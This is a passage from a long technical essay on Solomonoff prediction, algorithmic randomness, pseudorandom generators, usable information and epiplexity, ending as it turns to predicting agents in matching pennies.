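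Leike and Hutter place each remedy in the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks problems by how far they are from being computable. Semicomputable quantities are at level Σ₁. Above them, at level Δ₂, are the *limit-computable* quantities, for which a program can make an endless series of guesses that converges on the right value. The guesses may go up or down, and nobody can tell when they have settled. A program cannot approximate anything higher, even in this way, unless it can consult something that solves the halting problem.

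| Version of the prior | Probability of a string | Probability of the next symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Original, M | Semicomputable (Σ₁) | Limit-computable (Δ₂) |
| Rescaled | Limit-computable (Δ₂) | Limit-computable (Δ₂) |
| Without programs that stop printing | Π₂, not limit-computable | Δ₃, not limit-computable |
| Without them, then rescaled | Δ₃, not limit-computable | Δ₃, not limit-computable |

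None of the Δ₂ entries is semicomputable. The negative results in the last two rows hold for particular universal machines.

The next-symbol probability is harder to approximate than M(x) because it is a ratio of two numbers whose estimates both rise as more programs are found. Suppose the programs found so far contribute 1/32 to M(x1) and 2/32 to M(x), so the estimated probability of a 1 is 1/2. If a five-digit program then prints x0, the estimate of M(x) rises to 3/32 and the estimated probability falls to 1/3. If a four-digit program prints x1 after that, the estimated probability rises to 3/5.

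Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal must be at least limit-computable, since otherwise no real computer could approach it. Solomonoff's predictor is limit-computable, but Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* that the usual form of AIXI, an agent that chooses its actions using a version of the same mixture, is not limit-computable. A version of AIXI that only has to choose nearly optimal actions does meet the requirement.

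### The diagonal argument returns

Semicomputability seems to offer a way around Putnam's argument. Although no program can list exactly the computable measures, one can list all the semicomputable semimeasures, just as allowing partial functions makes it possible to list all programs. The mixture of these semimeasures, M, is also semicomputable, so it belongs to the class it covers.

Sterkenburg, who has made this criticism for years and restated it in 2026, replies that the escape works only for the probabilities of whole strings. A predictor needs the probability of the next symbol, and that is not semicomputable. His proof supposes that a program could approximate it from below. The program could then build a sequence as follows:

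1. Add 1s until the approximation shows that the next 1 has a probability above 1/2. This must happen eventually, because the sequence that continues with 1s for ever is computable and the predictor learns it.
2. Add a 0 instead.
3. Go back to step 1.

The sequence is computable because every wait ends. But the predictor gives the wrong symbol a probability above 1/2 infinitely many times, so it never learns the sequence, although it is supposed to learn every computable one. Leike and Hutter had already proved this with a more complicated argument.

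Accepting all limit-computable predictors doesn't help, because Putnam's original construction then works again with a halting decider. Sterkenburg explains that one or the other proof rules out the same move at every level of the hierarchy.

Anyone who uses an approximation in practice also has to stop refining it at some point and make a prediction. If a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is an ordinary computable predictor, so it fails on some computable sequence. If no program could make that decision, the approximation is no more usable than the exact predictor.

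Sterkenburg also asks why anyone who gives up computability should want semimeasures. A plain mixture of all the computable measures is reliable for each of them, and its probabilities always add up to 1. Solomonoff's version was attractive mainly because it seemed to keep the predictor close to computable.

### The predictor as a gold standard

Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that his method could still serve as "a kind of 'Gold standard'" for systems that learn from data. Rathmanner and Hutter compare it to perfect chess. Searching every possible continuation to the end of the game would give perfect play, but no computer could finish. Deep Blue searched far less and still beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that in practice it makes little difference whether an ideal is uncomputable or just requires far more computation than is feasible.

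They also point to successful applications in which researchers used ordinary file compressors to approximate Kolmogorov complexity, measuring how similar two objects are by how much one helps to describe the other. This method correctly reconstructed the evolutionary tree of 24 mammals from their DNA.

Sterkenburg objects that any computable predictor can count as an approximation of Solomonoff's predictor. One can design a universal machine that runs the chosen predictor before anything else, then set the time limit so that nothing else runs. Every approximation also lacks the reliability on all computable sources that made Solomonoff's predictor attractive.

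The comparison with chess is limited because nobody can calculate the ideal predictor's probabilities exactly, and those probabilities depend on the choice of universal machine. In chess, the rules determine which moves are perfect, so programmers can check a shallow search against positions they have solved completely. The regret bound is a more useful guide. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* notes that the argument works for any countable set of hypotheses. A designer who mixes a smaller, manageable set therefore gets the same guarantee relative to the members of that set, although the theory does not show which set to choose.

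### The choice of universal machine

Changing the machine, like changing the programming language, alters the length of the shortest program by no more than the length of an interpreter, but that can be enough to reverse a prediction. Suppose that on one machine "repeat 01" takes 5 bits and "print 01 five times, then only 1s" takes 15. Both programs fit 0101010101, but the shorter one has 1,024 times as much weight, so the next bit is more likely to be 0. On a machine that swaps the two lengths, 1 is more likely by the same margin.

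In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) calls machines of the second kind "gruesome", after "grue", a colour the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented. Something is grue if it is green and someone has already observed it, or if it is blue and nobody has. All the emeralds observed so far are both green and grue, and which description is simpler depends on which words a language treats as basic.

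Defenders reply that the differences disappear as data accumulate. If the next symbol is a 0, it eliminates the gruesome program. Other programs that switch to 1s later may survive, but they cannot all have large weights because the weights add up to at most 1. For any computable source, the predictions of any two machines converge with probability 1. But Sterkenburg notes that for every two versions of the predictor, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge.

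Neth argues that this appeal to convergence conflicts with the usual answer to uncomputability, which is to use computable approximations to the predictor. Two such approximations need not converge, even on data from a computable source. A defender must therefore either keep the uncomputable predictor or justify the choice of machine without appealing to convergence.

Rathmanner and Hutter suggest starting the sequence with all existing scientific knowledge, so that the predictor has a lot of data before its first real prediction. The predictions from most reasonable machines then agree. But for any finite body of knowledge, one can still get any next prediction by choosing a suitable machine, and ruling out such machines requires an account of which machines are natural. They propose that two natural machines should have short interpreters for each other. As they admit, this requires an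 agreed machine to start from, and there isn't one.

How much the choice of language matters depends on how long the interpreters are. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025) collects several estimates. Kolmogorov expected reasonable choices to differ by hundreds of bits, and Leonid Levin, who made Solomonoff's theory rigorous, hoped to reduce this to tens. John Tromp built a universal program of 425 bits in a very simple language. But an interpreter for a practical language such as Pascal once took several kilobytes, which suggests differences of 10,000 to 100,000 bits.

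A difference of 300 bits matters little when the data run to millions of symbols. But it is a factor of 2^300, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, in the weights, which would outweigh the evidence from any short sequence. The problem is worse for agents. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) describe choices of machine that make AIXI misbehave drastically, and know of no theorem that limits the damage as the regret bound does for prediction.

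### Whether the theory justifies Occam's razor

Solomonoff's prior seems to derive Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses, from almost no assumptions. Rathmanner and Hutter start by treating all programs of a given length as equally likely. A short program can be extended to that length in many more ways than a long one, and the extra digits don't change its output, so simple outputs get most of the probability. They regard this as a fundamental justification of the razor.

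Sterkenburg disagrees because the proof of reliability doesn't use simplicity, only the assumption that every hypothesis has a positive weight. In the toy example, swapping the weights of "repeat 01" and "all zeros" makes the odds after ten symbols 2,048 to 1 instead of 512 to 1, and the mixture learns the pattern either way. Sterkenburg has also proved that writing the programs with a biased coin instead of a fair one produces the same class of predictors, although short programs are then no longer automatically the most probable.

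Any weighting has to favour a minority of hypotheses. If the weights add up to at most 1, no more than a thousand hypotheses can have a weight of 1/1,000 or more. But any hypotheses can be chosen to receive the largest weights. Giving those weights to short programs keeps losses small when the true source has a short program, so the advantage of Occam's razor depends on what the world is like. The theorem quantifies the loss from a wrong guess, but it gives no independent reason to expect the true source to have a short program.

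### Computable descendants

Several predictors keep the weighted mixture but give something up to become computable. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, from 2002, gives less weight to programs that take a long time to run. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) analyses it and introduces a variant in which a program of ℓ bits that takes t steps to print x contributes 2^−ℓ/t. Doubling the running time therefore halves the contribution, as does adding one bit, so a 10-bit program that takes 1,024 steps counts as much as a 15-bit program that takes 32. The strings that no program can print within a million steps have a combined probability of at most one in a million.

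In the table below, n is the length of the data. *Polynomial* time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. In *exponential* time the number of steps grows like 2ⁿ, and in *doubly exponential* time it grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ.

| Predictor | What it provably learns | Computing time in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Variant by Filan and colleagues | Any source whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time | At most doubly exponential, but not polynomial |
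| Schmidhuber's speed prior | Any fixed sequence that a program prints in polynomial time | At most exponential, but not polynomial |
| Vovk's predictor (1989) | Sources within limits on time and information chosen in advance | Polynomial |
| Context tree weighting | Sources in which each symbol depends on at most d previous ones | Fast enough for practical use |

Both speed priors learn more slowly than Solomonoff's predictor. On a fixed sequence that a program prints in polynomial time, either one may make mistakes that grow in number with the logarithm of the sequence's length, whereas Solomonoff's predictor makes at most a fixed number. The extra mistakes come from dividing by t. If t is n³, for example, its logarithm is three times the logarithm of n. For random sources, Filan and colleagues compare their variant with a predictor that knows the true probabilities. If that predictor makes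 L mistakes on average in n predictions, the variant makes at most 2D + 2√(LD) more on average, where D grows no faster than the logarithm of n.

Filan and colleagues have no such result for Schmidhuber's prior, which in effect counts the length of each program twice. A typical sequence of n coin tosses has no program much shorter than n bits. Counting that length twice suggests a probability of about 2^−2n, when the true probability is 2^−n, so their proof guarantees only that regret grows at most in proportion to n. They suspect that no better proof exists.

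The diagonal argument explains why neither speed prior can be computed in polynomial time in the worst case. If one could, a program that contradicted its prediction at every step would also run in polynomial time. The prior would then have to predict the resulting sequence with few mistakes, yet it would be wrong about every symbol. On a sequence that a program prints in polynomial time, Schmidhuber's prior can also be approximated in polynomial time, but the best known method for the variant still takes exponential time.

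Vladimir Vovk's predictor avoids the contradiction because its user must fix the limits on computation beforehand, and the sequence that defeats it takes longer to compute than those limits allow. If the user chooses a limit of n³ steps, the predictor is not guaranteed to succeed on a source that needs n⁴.

Context tree weighting, originally a method of data compression, is much less general. Each hypothesis is a tree that uses up to d previous symbols to give a probability for the next one. There are 458,330 trees of depth five or less and about 210 billion of depth six or less, but the method uses a single data structure to calculate the exact weighted sum over all of them without evaluating each one separately. It can learn essentially the laws to which Carnap wanted to restrict inductive logic, so it cannot learn Turing's sequence of growing blocks either.

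## Random and pseudorandom sequences: why unpredictability is stated against a class of predictors

One class of predictors can fail on a sequence, such as Turing's growing blocks, that another class predicts easily. But if every function counts as a predictor, every infinite sequence is perfectly predictable, even one produced by coin tosses, because some function ignores the past and gives the right symbol every time. Calling a sequence unpredictable is therefore meaningful only if we say which predictors fail on it.

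Macleod, Pokrovskii and Rachinskii (2009), in *Universal Relationships in Measures of Unpredictability*, measure the unpredictability of a binary sequence by the lowest long-run error rate that predictors in a chosen class can reach. In one of their examples, the binary digits of π, a program that calculates π makes no mistakes, but any finite automaton makes infinitely many. If an automaton ever stopped making mistakes, every digit it read from then on would match its prediction, so its current state would determine its next one. Because it has only finitely many states, it would eventually return to an earlier one and repeat the same predictions. The digits of π would then have to repeat as well, but they never settle into a repeating pattern.

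### Tests that a program can carry out

We cannot determine from probability theory alone which individual sequences are random. A fair coin produces 20 ones in a row with a probability of 1 in 1,048,576, the same as any other particular result of 20 tosses. In 1919 Richard von Mises proposed calling an infinite sequence random if the proportion of 1s stays the same in every subsequence that a rule can select. If every rule is allowed, no sequence qualifies, because one rule selects exactly the places where the 1s are. In 1940 Alonzo Church allowed only computable rules, but Jean Ville had already shown that no countable set of selection rules is enough. A sequence can satisfy them all even though the proportion of 1s so far never rises above one half, which has probability zero for a fair coin.

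Per Martin-Löf solved the problem in 1966 by allowing every statistical test that a program can carry out, as Franklin and Porter explain in *Key developments in algorithmic randomness* (2020). In his definition, a test has levels 1, 2, 3 and so on. For each level, a program lists finite strings, and the test rejects at that level every sequence that begins with one of them. The probability that a fair coin produces a sequence rejected at level i must be at most 2^−i. A sequence *fails* the test if it is rejected at every level, and it is *Martin-Löf random* if it fails no test.

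For example, one test catches sequences in which every even-numbered digit is 0. At level i it rejects a sequence if its first i even-numbered digits are all 0, which happens with probability 2^−i. Another test rejects a sequence at level i if its first i digits match those of a fixed sequence y, so y itself fails. This test is legitimate only if y is computable, because otherwise no program can list the beginnings of y. Without this restriction, every sequence would fail the test built from it, and no sequence would be random.

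There are only countably many programs, and so only countably many tests. For each test, the set of sequences that fail it has probability zero, and countably many such sets together still have probability zero. A fair coin therefore produces a Martin-Löf random sequence with probability 1.

### Compression and betting

One test rejects a sequence at level i if some program prints a beginning of the sequence that is at least i bits longer than the program. A program of ℓ bits can only lead the test to reject sequences that start with the string it prints. That string must have at least ℓ + i bits, so coin tosses produce it with probability at most 2^−ℓ × 2^−i. If no program is the beginning of another, the terms 2^−ℓ add up to at most 1, so the total probability at level i is at most 2^−i, as the definition requires.

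This test is universal: a sequence that fails any test also fails this one, because every test provides a way to compress the sequences it rejects. The strings listed at level i have a total probability of at most 2^−i, so a code for one of them can be roughly i bits shorter than the string. In the example with zeros, a program can store the odd-numbered digits and fill in the rest, which halves the length. Leonid Levin and Claus-Peter Schnorr independently proved that a sequence is Martin-Löf random if and only if, for some constant c, its first n digits have a Kolmogorov complexity of at least n − c for every n.

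The theorem fails if one program may be the beginning of another, because a program's length then carries information beyond its digits. Suppose the first few digits of a sequence encode the number m. A program consisting of the next m digits can compute the first few from its own length, then print both. Martin-Löf showed that every sequence, however random, has infinitely many beginnings that can be shortened this way, by about log₂ n bits for a beginning of n digits.

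Schnorr gave a third account, in terms of gambling. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money and, before each digit, divides all of it between bets on 0 and 1. The stake on the correct digit doubles, and the gambler loses the other. Mathematicians call such a strategy a *martingale*, and it succeeds on a sequence if the gambler's capital grows without limit. The gambler can succeed on the sequence with zeros in the even places by splitting the money equally before each odd-numbered digit and staking everything on 0 before each even-numbered one. This turns 1 unit into 1,024 after 20 digits.

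Tests and bets are easy to convert into each other. To turn a test into bets, the gambler stakes 1/2 on a rejection at level 1, 1/4 on a rejection at level 2, and so on. At fair odds, a stake of 2^−i on an event with a probability of at most 2^−i pays at least 1 unit, so the winnings are unlimited if the sequence fails the test. Conversely, a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets at fair odds has at most a 2^−i chance of ever reaching 2^i, so level i of a test can reject a sequence when the gambler reaches 2^i.

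Betting is another way to express log loss. A predictor becomes a gambler if it starts with 1 unit of money and, before each digit, divides its money between 0 and 1 in proportion to its probabilities. After n digits its capital is 2^(n − L), where L is its total loss in bits. A predictor that always gives 1 a probability of 3/4 loses about 3.245 bits on 1101, which leaves the gambler with about 1.69 units. It loses 8 bits on 0000, which leaves 1/16 of a unit. The gambler's capital grows without limit exactly when n − L, the predictor's advantage over guessing, does.

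A gambler can turn even a slight advantage in prediction into a large gain. Suppose a rule predicts the next digit correctly 51 per cent of the time, and the gambler stakes 2 per cent of the current capital on each prediction. A correct prediction multiplies the capital by 1.02 and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.98. After a million digits, the capital has grown by a factor of about 2^288. So if no computable betting strategy succeeds on a sequence, no computable rule can keep predicting its digits with a success rate above one half.

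### Strategies that a gambler could really use

Schnorr's theorem describes Martin-Löf randomness in terms of betting strategies whose capital is only semicomputable, so a program cannot always compute how much to bet. Solomonoff's predictor has the same limitation, and it provides essentially the best such strategy.

Schnorr objected to this and proposed calling a sequence *computably random* if it defeats every strategy whose capital a program can calculate. He also proposed a still weaker definition, now called Schnorr randomness, because a gambler's winnings might grow too slowly for anyone to notice. Martin-Löf's definition is still the standard one. According to a textbook passage quoted in *On the close interaction between algorithmic randomness and constructive/computable measure theory* (2018), this is partly because it came first and partly because it has universal tests, which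 Schnorr randomness lacks.

Computable randomness suits prediction better than Martin-Löf randomness does, because a predictor has to output its probabilities. A sequence is computably random exactly when, for each computable predictor, there is a fixed limit on how many bits it can gain over guessing, however long the sequence continues. No single computable strategy can replace all the others, because for any such strategy, Putnam's construction produces a sequence on which that strategy never gains and another always wins. The choice between the two definitions matters little for negative results, because every Martin-Löf random sequence is also computably random.

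### Why the class contains all computable functions

For any countable class of predictors, whether it contains all finite automata or just one neural network, almost every sequence is unpredictable to every member of the class. Countability therefore ensures that some sequences satisfy the definition, but it does not explain why theorists usually choose the computable functions.

One reason is that the class of all computable predictors is the same whichever general-purpose programming language or computer is used. In contrast, "predictors of at most a million characters" is a different class in Python and in C, and "predictors that take at most a million steps" depends on what the machine can do in one step.

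If the Church–Turing thesis is correct, the class also contains every prediction rule that anyone could carry out, including rules that nobody has thought of yet. A proof that no computable function can predict something will therefore still apply to whatever replaces today's language models, while a proof about those models alone might not.

The class of predictors could also include those that consult a halting decider. For example, no program can predict the binary digits of Chaitin's number Ω, the probability that a program written by coin tosses halts, because they form a Martin-Löf random sequence. Anyone with a halting decider could calculate them all. Since nobody can have a halting decider, there is little practical reason to define unpredictability against this larger class.

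Unpredictability to every computable predictor is still a demanding standard. Every computable sequence has a computable predictor, so a program without outside input cannot generate a sequence that meets this standard, however chaotic the output looks.

### What carries over to a trained model

A neural network calculates its probabilities by ordinary arithmetic, so it is a computable predictor. So is a program that keeps training the network as data arrive. If every computable predictor fails on a sequence of coin tosses, then every trained model fails on it too, given the same information, though a model that has seen a recording of the tosses can repeat them.

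Compression limits how much a model can gain by memorising. A model's code and weights, together with a record of what it failed to predict, are enough to reconstruct the data. If the model takes up s bits and its log loss on a string is L bits, the string's complexity is at most about s + L. For an incompressible n-bit string, L must therefore be at least about n − s, so the model can beat guessing by at most about s bits, its own size. A network with a billion 16-bit weights could memorise at most about 2 gigabytes of coin tosses and would have to guess the rest.

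A neural network may fail to predict a sequence even when some computable function can predict it. The right program may be too large to store or too slow to run, and even if it is neither, training may never find it. So positive theorems about the whole class of computable predictors, such as Solomonoff's bound on regret, guarantee nothing about any particular network.

### A million digits from a 256-bit seed

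Pseudorandom generators are the clearest case of this gap. A generator is a program that turns a short random string, the *seed*, into a much longer string. Suppose the seed has 256 bits, the program has 10,000 and the output has a million. The program and seed together then describe the output in 10,256 bits, about 1 per cent of its length. The generator can produce at most 2^256 of the 2^1,000,000 strings of that length.

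A predictor with enough time could exploit this by running the generator on every seed and discarding the seeds whose output does not match the digits so far. After a few hundred digits, usually only one seed would remain, and every later prediction would be correct. If the predictor weighted all the seeds equally at the start, it would lose at most 256 bits over the million digits, compared with a million bits for guessing. But trying every seed at a rate of 10¹⁸ per second would take more than 10⁵¹ years.

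Cryptographers call a generator secure if no efficient algorithm can tell its output from coin tosses. More exactly, let A be any polynomial-time algorithm that returns 0 or 1. The probability that A returns 1 on the generator's output, with a random seed, must differ only negligibly from the probability that it returns 1 on coin tosses. A difference is negligible if it eventually shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of the seed's length.

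Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that this is equivalent to no efficient predictor being able to predict the next digit with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. One direction is easy to see. If a predictor got 510,000 of the million digits right, one could test any string by running the predictor on it and counting its correct predictions. On coin tosses the count would be about 500,000, with a standard deviation of 500, so checking whether it exceeds 505,000 would almost always distinguish the generator's output from coin tosses.

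The definition requires choosing the predictor before drawing the seed at random. This order matters because, for any one seed, a short and fast predictor exists that contains the seed and is always right. The definition also concerns what happens as seeds get longer, because for a fixed length of 256 bits, trying every seed takes a fixed number of steps. In practice, people call a particular generator secure when the best known attack would take far too long.

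*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the practical example of JAX, a machine learning library that produces random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key. *Experimentally Probing the Algorithmic Randomness and Incomputability of Quantum Randomness* (2018) points out that a single Martin-Löf test rejects every computable sequence, so all such generators fail it if they run for ever. But the definition of a Martin-Löf test sets no time limit, and a test that has to search for the seed by brute force will not finish in practice.

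### Usable information

Information theory, in the form that Claude Shannon gave it, also ignores computing time. An intercepted message in a standard cipher contains a great deal of Shannon information about the sender's plans, because an observer with unlimited time could decrypt it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, instead make the observer part of the definition. They start with a *predictive family* V, the set of models that the observer is able to use. The usable information that X provides about Y is

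I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X),

where H_V(Y) is the lowest average log loss that a model in V can achieve on Y without seeing X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest it can achieve after seeing X. The observer must be free to ignore X, which ensures that the difference is never negative. If V contains every possible model, the formula gives Shannon's mutual information.

Suppose X consists of two fair coin tosses, and Y is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. X carries 1 bit of Shannon information about Y, because X determines Y. If the models in V can look at only one of the two tosses, X provides no usable information, since either toss alone leaves Y at 50–50. If someone else compares the tosses and writes the answer in the first position, the usable information rises to 1 bit. Processing alone can never increase Shannon information, but it can increase usable information, as when a message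 is decrypted.

Usable information also depends on direction, unlike Shannon's mutual information, which is the same in both directions. A *one-way function* is easy to compute, but no efficient algorithm can reverse it with more than a negligible chance of success. Multiplying two large primes is a familiar candidate. If V contains every efficient model, the input x provides much more usable information about the function's value than the value provides about x.

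Enlarging a family cannot raise its lowest loss, so if a family fails, every family it contains fails too. The same asymmetry holds between computable functions and trained models. Xu and colleagues also prove that one can estimate usable information from samples if the family is not too complex, typically with an error that shrinks like 1/√N for N samples. The drawback is that the amount of usable information depends on the family. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses this dependence to study the internal representations of neural networks, which can contain all the information about a label in a form that a simple model cannot use.

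### The best efficient model of a generator

In *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) works out what an ideal learner would learn from a secure pseudorandom generator. Fortnow represents a trained model as a probability distribution that a polynomial-size circuit can compute. The circuit can differ for each string length and may contain information that took a long time to obtain. This information represents the model's weights, which take months of training to produce even though the finished model answers quickly.

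Let D be the distribution of the generator's output and U the distribution of coin tosses. With a 256-bit seed and a million digits, the KL divergence of D from U is 1,000,000 − 256 = 999,744 bits, so the two are far apart. Suppose a model μ of Fortnow's kind predicts D at least as well as U does. By his theorem, the divergence of U from μ is negligible. Such a model that learns the generator's output as well as possible is therefore almost identical to U.

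The proof uses the number f(x), which is the model's loss on a string x minus n, the loss from guessing all n digits.

1. On coin tosses, the average of f is the divergence of U from μ, which is never negative.
2. On the generator's output, the average of f is zero or less, because the model does at least as well as guessing.
3. An efficient program can calculate f, so the two averages can differ only negligibly. Otherwise f would provide a way of telling the generator from coin tosses.

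The divergence in step 1 therefore lies between zero and a negligible amount. Steps 1 and 3 also show that no such model can beat guessing on the generator's output by more than a negligible amount on average, whereas an unlimited predictor would save almost a million bits.

Step 3 works only if the values of f stay within a polynomial range, so Fortnow assumes that the model gives no string an extremely small probability. The softmax function at the end of a language model normally ensures this. Without the assumption, he can still prove that the total difference between the probabilities under μ and under U is negligible.

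Fortnow concludes that machine learning handles a complicated world by treating what it cannot compute as random. The theorem illustrates this idea but does not establish it in general, because cryptographers design generators to have no structure that an efficient observer could use, while most natural data have plenty of such structure. The theorem still limits what trained models can do, and the limit is at least as strict if real networks can do less than Fortnow's circuits.

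He also gives an example in which a good model exists but training cannot find it. The data are pairs of an encrypted message and its original, all encrypted with the same secret key. A small, fast model with the key in its weights can predict each original perfectly from the encrypted message. But an efficient training method that found this model from examples would have broken the cipher. So even a proof that an efficient predictor exists does not guarantee that anyone can train one.

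### Epiplexity

Coin tosses and a simple repeating pattern have something in common, which is that neither leaves a model with much to learn. Finzi and colleagues define *epiplexity*, short for epistemic complexity, to measure how much structure an observer with limited computing time can find in data. For data X and a time limit T, they consider every program P that can calculate probabilities and draw samples within the limit. They choose the program P* that minimises

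|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

the length of the program plus its expected log loss on the data. The length of P* is the epiplexity, and its expected loss is the *time-bounded entropy*, the part of the data that remains unpredictable. Coin tosses have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because the best program just says "probability 1/2 each time". A repeating pattern has little of either.

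For an observer limited to polynomial time, Finzi and colleagues prove that a secure generator's output looks the same as coin tosses by both measures. For the generator above, the various measures of information come out roughly as follows:

| Measure | Bits in the million digits |
|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | 256 |
| Kolmogorov complexity | At most about 10,256 |
| Time-bounded entropy | About 1,000,000 |
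| Epiplexity | A small constant |

Theorists have proved much less about data with *high* epiplexity. If one-way functions exist, some sources have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, which is only about 20 bits for a million digits. The case that real data contain far more structure than this depends on experiments.

Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks and measuring how the loss falls. In the simpler of their two methods, which they acknowledge is not rigorous, the estimate is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. This area is small if the loss never falls, or falls at once and then stays level, and large if the loss keeps falling for a long time because the network is learning a lot from the data. The slower method, which gives an explicit code for the trained network, usually produces estimates several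 times smaller, but the two mostly rank datasets similarly.

One experiment used cellular automata, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1 and all update at once by a fixed rule. A cell's new state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's state, so every step shifts the pattern one cell to the right and swaps its 0s and 1s. Under rule 30, a cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's state if the cell itself or its right neighbour (or both) is 1, and otherwise copies its left neighbour. Starting from 0001000, this gives 0011100 and then 0110010, and the pattern soon looks random. Rule 54 produces a mixture of order and disorder.

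The networks saw a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. Each dataset contained 100 million tokens.

| Rule | Progress in training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Quickly learned the task | Low | Low |
| 30 | None | High | Low |
| 54 | Slow but continuing | Medium | High |

A program a few lines long can calculate the correct answer for rule 30 with 64 × 48 = 3,072 applications of the rule, which takes a computer a tiny fraction of a second. The row is therefore not pseudorandom for an observer who has the starting row and knows the rule. The experiment shows only what these networks failed to learn with this amount of training, and networks trained this way are a much smaller class than all programs within the same time limit. In a related experiment with rule 54, a network that worked through the intermediate steps at first did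 worse than one that predicted the final row directly, but suddenly overtook it with enough computation.

In a third experiment, the networks had to predict 4 steps of rule 30 on 32 cells without seeing the first h cells of the starting row. The lowest loss they reached was h bits, as expected with 2^h possible starting rows. The computation needed to reach that loss grew exponentially with h, which suggests that the networks were in effect trying every possible row. Generating the data requires no such search, so prediction can be much harder than generation even when both follow from the same simple rule.

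Finzi and colleagues also applied the method to ordinary data, with a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. Text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess games and small images from the CIFAR-5M dataset. More than 99 per cent of the information in the images was unpredictable at that budget, and most of that unpredictable information was the exact values of pixels.

### One-way functions and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

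The definitions of usable information and epiplexity need no unproved assumptions, but the theorems about generators are useful only if secure generators exist. Secure generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. Johan Håstad and three colleagues proved in 1999 that any one-way function can be used to build a secure generator. Conversely, a secure generator is itself hard to reverse, because anyone who recovered the seed could predict the rest of the output. According to Quanta Magazine, nobody has proved that any function now in use is one-way, and secure cryptography is impossible if one-way functions don't exist. A proof that they exist would also show that P is not equal to NP.

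The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a different conjecture. It stated that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed δ above zero. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula of a certain form can be made true by choosing values for its n variables. AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, and *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (Siggy, 2026) outlines the argument.

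The refutation does not affect the theorems of Fortnow and of Finzi and colleagues, because one-way functions only have to resist polynomial-time algorithms, and an algorithm can refute the hypothesis while being far slower than that. For example, an algorithm that takes 2^(n/log₂ n) steps would be fast enough to refute it, but with a million variables this is more than 2^50,000 steps. The hypothesis was also about the hardest formulas, whereas a one-way function has to be hard to reverse on almost all inputs, so even if the hypothesis had been true, it would not have been enough by itself to show that one-way functions exist.

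Some researchers had hoped to bridge that gap. Quantum Zeitgeist's *one way functions linked to computational limits and state generation* describes a paper by Pouria Fallahpour and colleagues that investigates how to derive one-way functions from the hypothesis, using transformations that discard some information about a problem. Such derivations can no longer rely on the hypothesis.

The refutation also rules out the strongest form of security for some very simple generators. One can write the search for a seed as a 3-SAT formula with roughly one variable per logic gate in the generator. If the number of gates grows only in proportion to the length of the seed, the new algorithms find the seed in less than exponential time. This doesn't settle how secure a particular cipher with a 256-bit key is, because its formula has far more than 256 variables.

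The main evidence that any generator is secure is that people have tried to break it and failed, and they are now using AI to try. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made an attack on the AES-128 cipher 200 to 800 times faster. The attack covers only seven of the cipher's ten rounds and still needs an impractical amount of data. In late November, Anthropic announced an algorithm that could in theory solve some of the problems behind encryption designed to resist quantum computers, though Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, sees no immediate threat. Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, writes that unpublished findings at OpenAI and Anthropic prompted a warning from the US National Security Agency, but that, as far as outsiders can tell, nobody has "cracked"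 current encryption.

Breaking one cipher would affect only the generators that use it, but much more would become predictable if there were no one-way functions at all. Fortnow cites work by Shuichi Hirahara and Mikito Nanashima showing that, without cryptography, efficient algorithms could learn certain distributions well if the source starts from a fairly small hidden state.

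## Predicting programs and agents as powerful as the predictor

An agent's behaviour, unlike the output of a pseudorandom generator, may well depend on who is trying to predict it, especially if the agent gains from being unpredictable and is making predictions of its own. The simplest example is matching pennies, a game in which two players choose heads or tails at the same time. A wins a dollar from B if the choices match, and B wins a dollar from A if they differ. Either player could win every round by predicting the other.

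### Why both players cannot be right

Suppose each player predicts a definite move and makes the winning reply. A plays whatever it expects from B, and B plays the opposite of whatever it expects from A. If both predictions were correct, A's move would be the same as B's and also different from it. So at least one player is wrong in every round, however capable they are. Over any series of rounds, one of the players is wrong in at least half of them.

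Access to each other's code does not help. A could run B's program to find out B's move, but if B's program runs A's in the same way, neither run finishes. Each calculation would have to take longer than the other, because each contains the other.

Svozil (2026), in *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading*, describes the same conflict between a trader and a market. For any computable trading rule, a version of Putnam's construction gives a price program that makes every position the rule takes lose money. Conversely, for any computable price program that changes the price at every step, there is a trading program that profits at every step. Each construction works because the winning program is written after the other is fixed, which cannot be true of both sides in a single interaction.

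Random play removes the contradiction. If both players toss fair coins, neither can foresee the other's individual moves, but each can correctly assign a probability of 1/2 to the other playing heads. Neither can do better by changing its strategy. This is the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of strategies in which each is a best reply to the others. The important question is whether players who start out ignorant of each other will learn to play this way.

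### When payoffs are private

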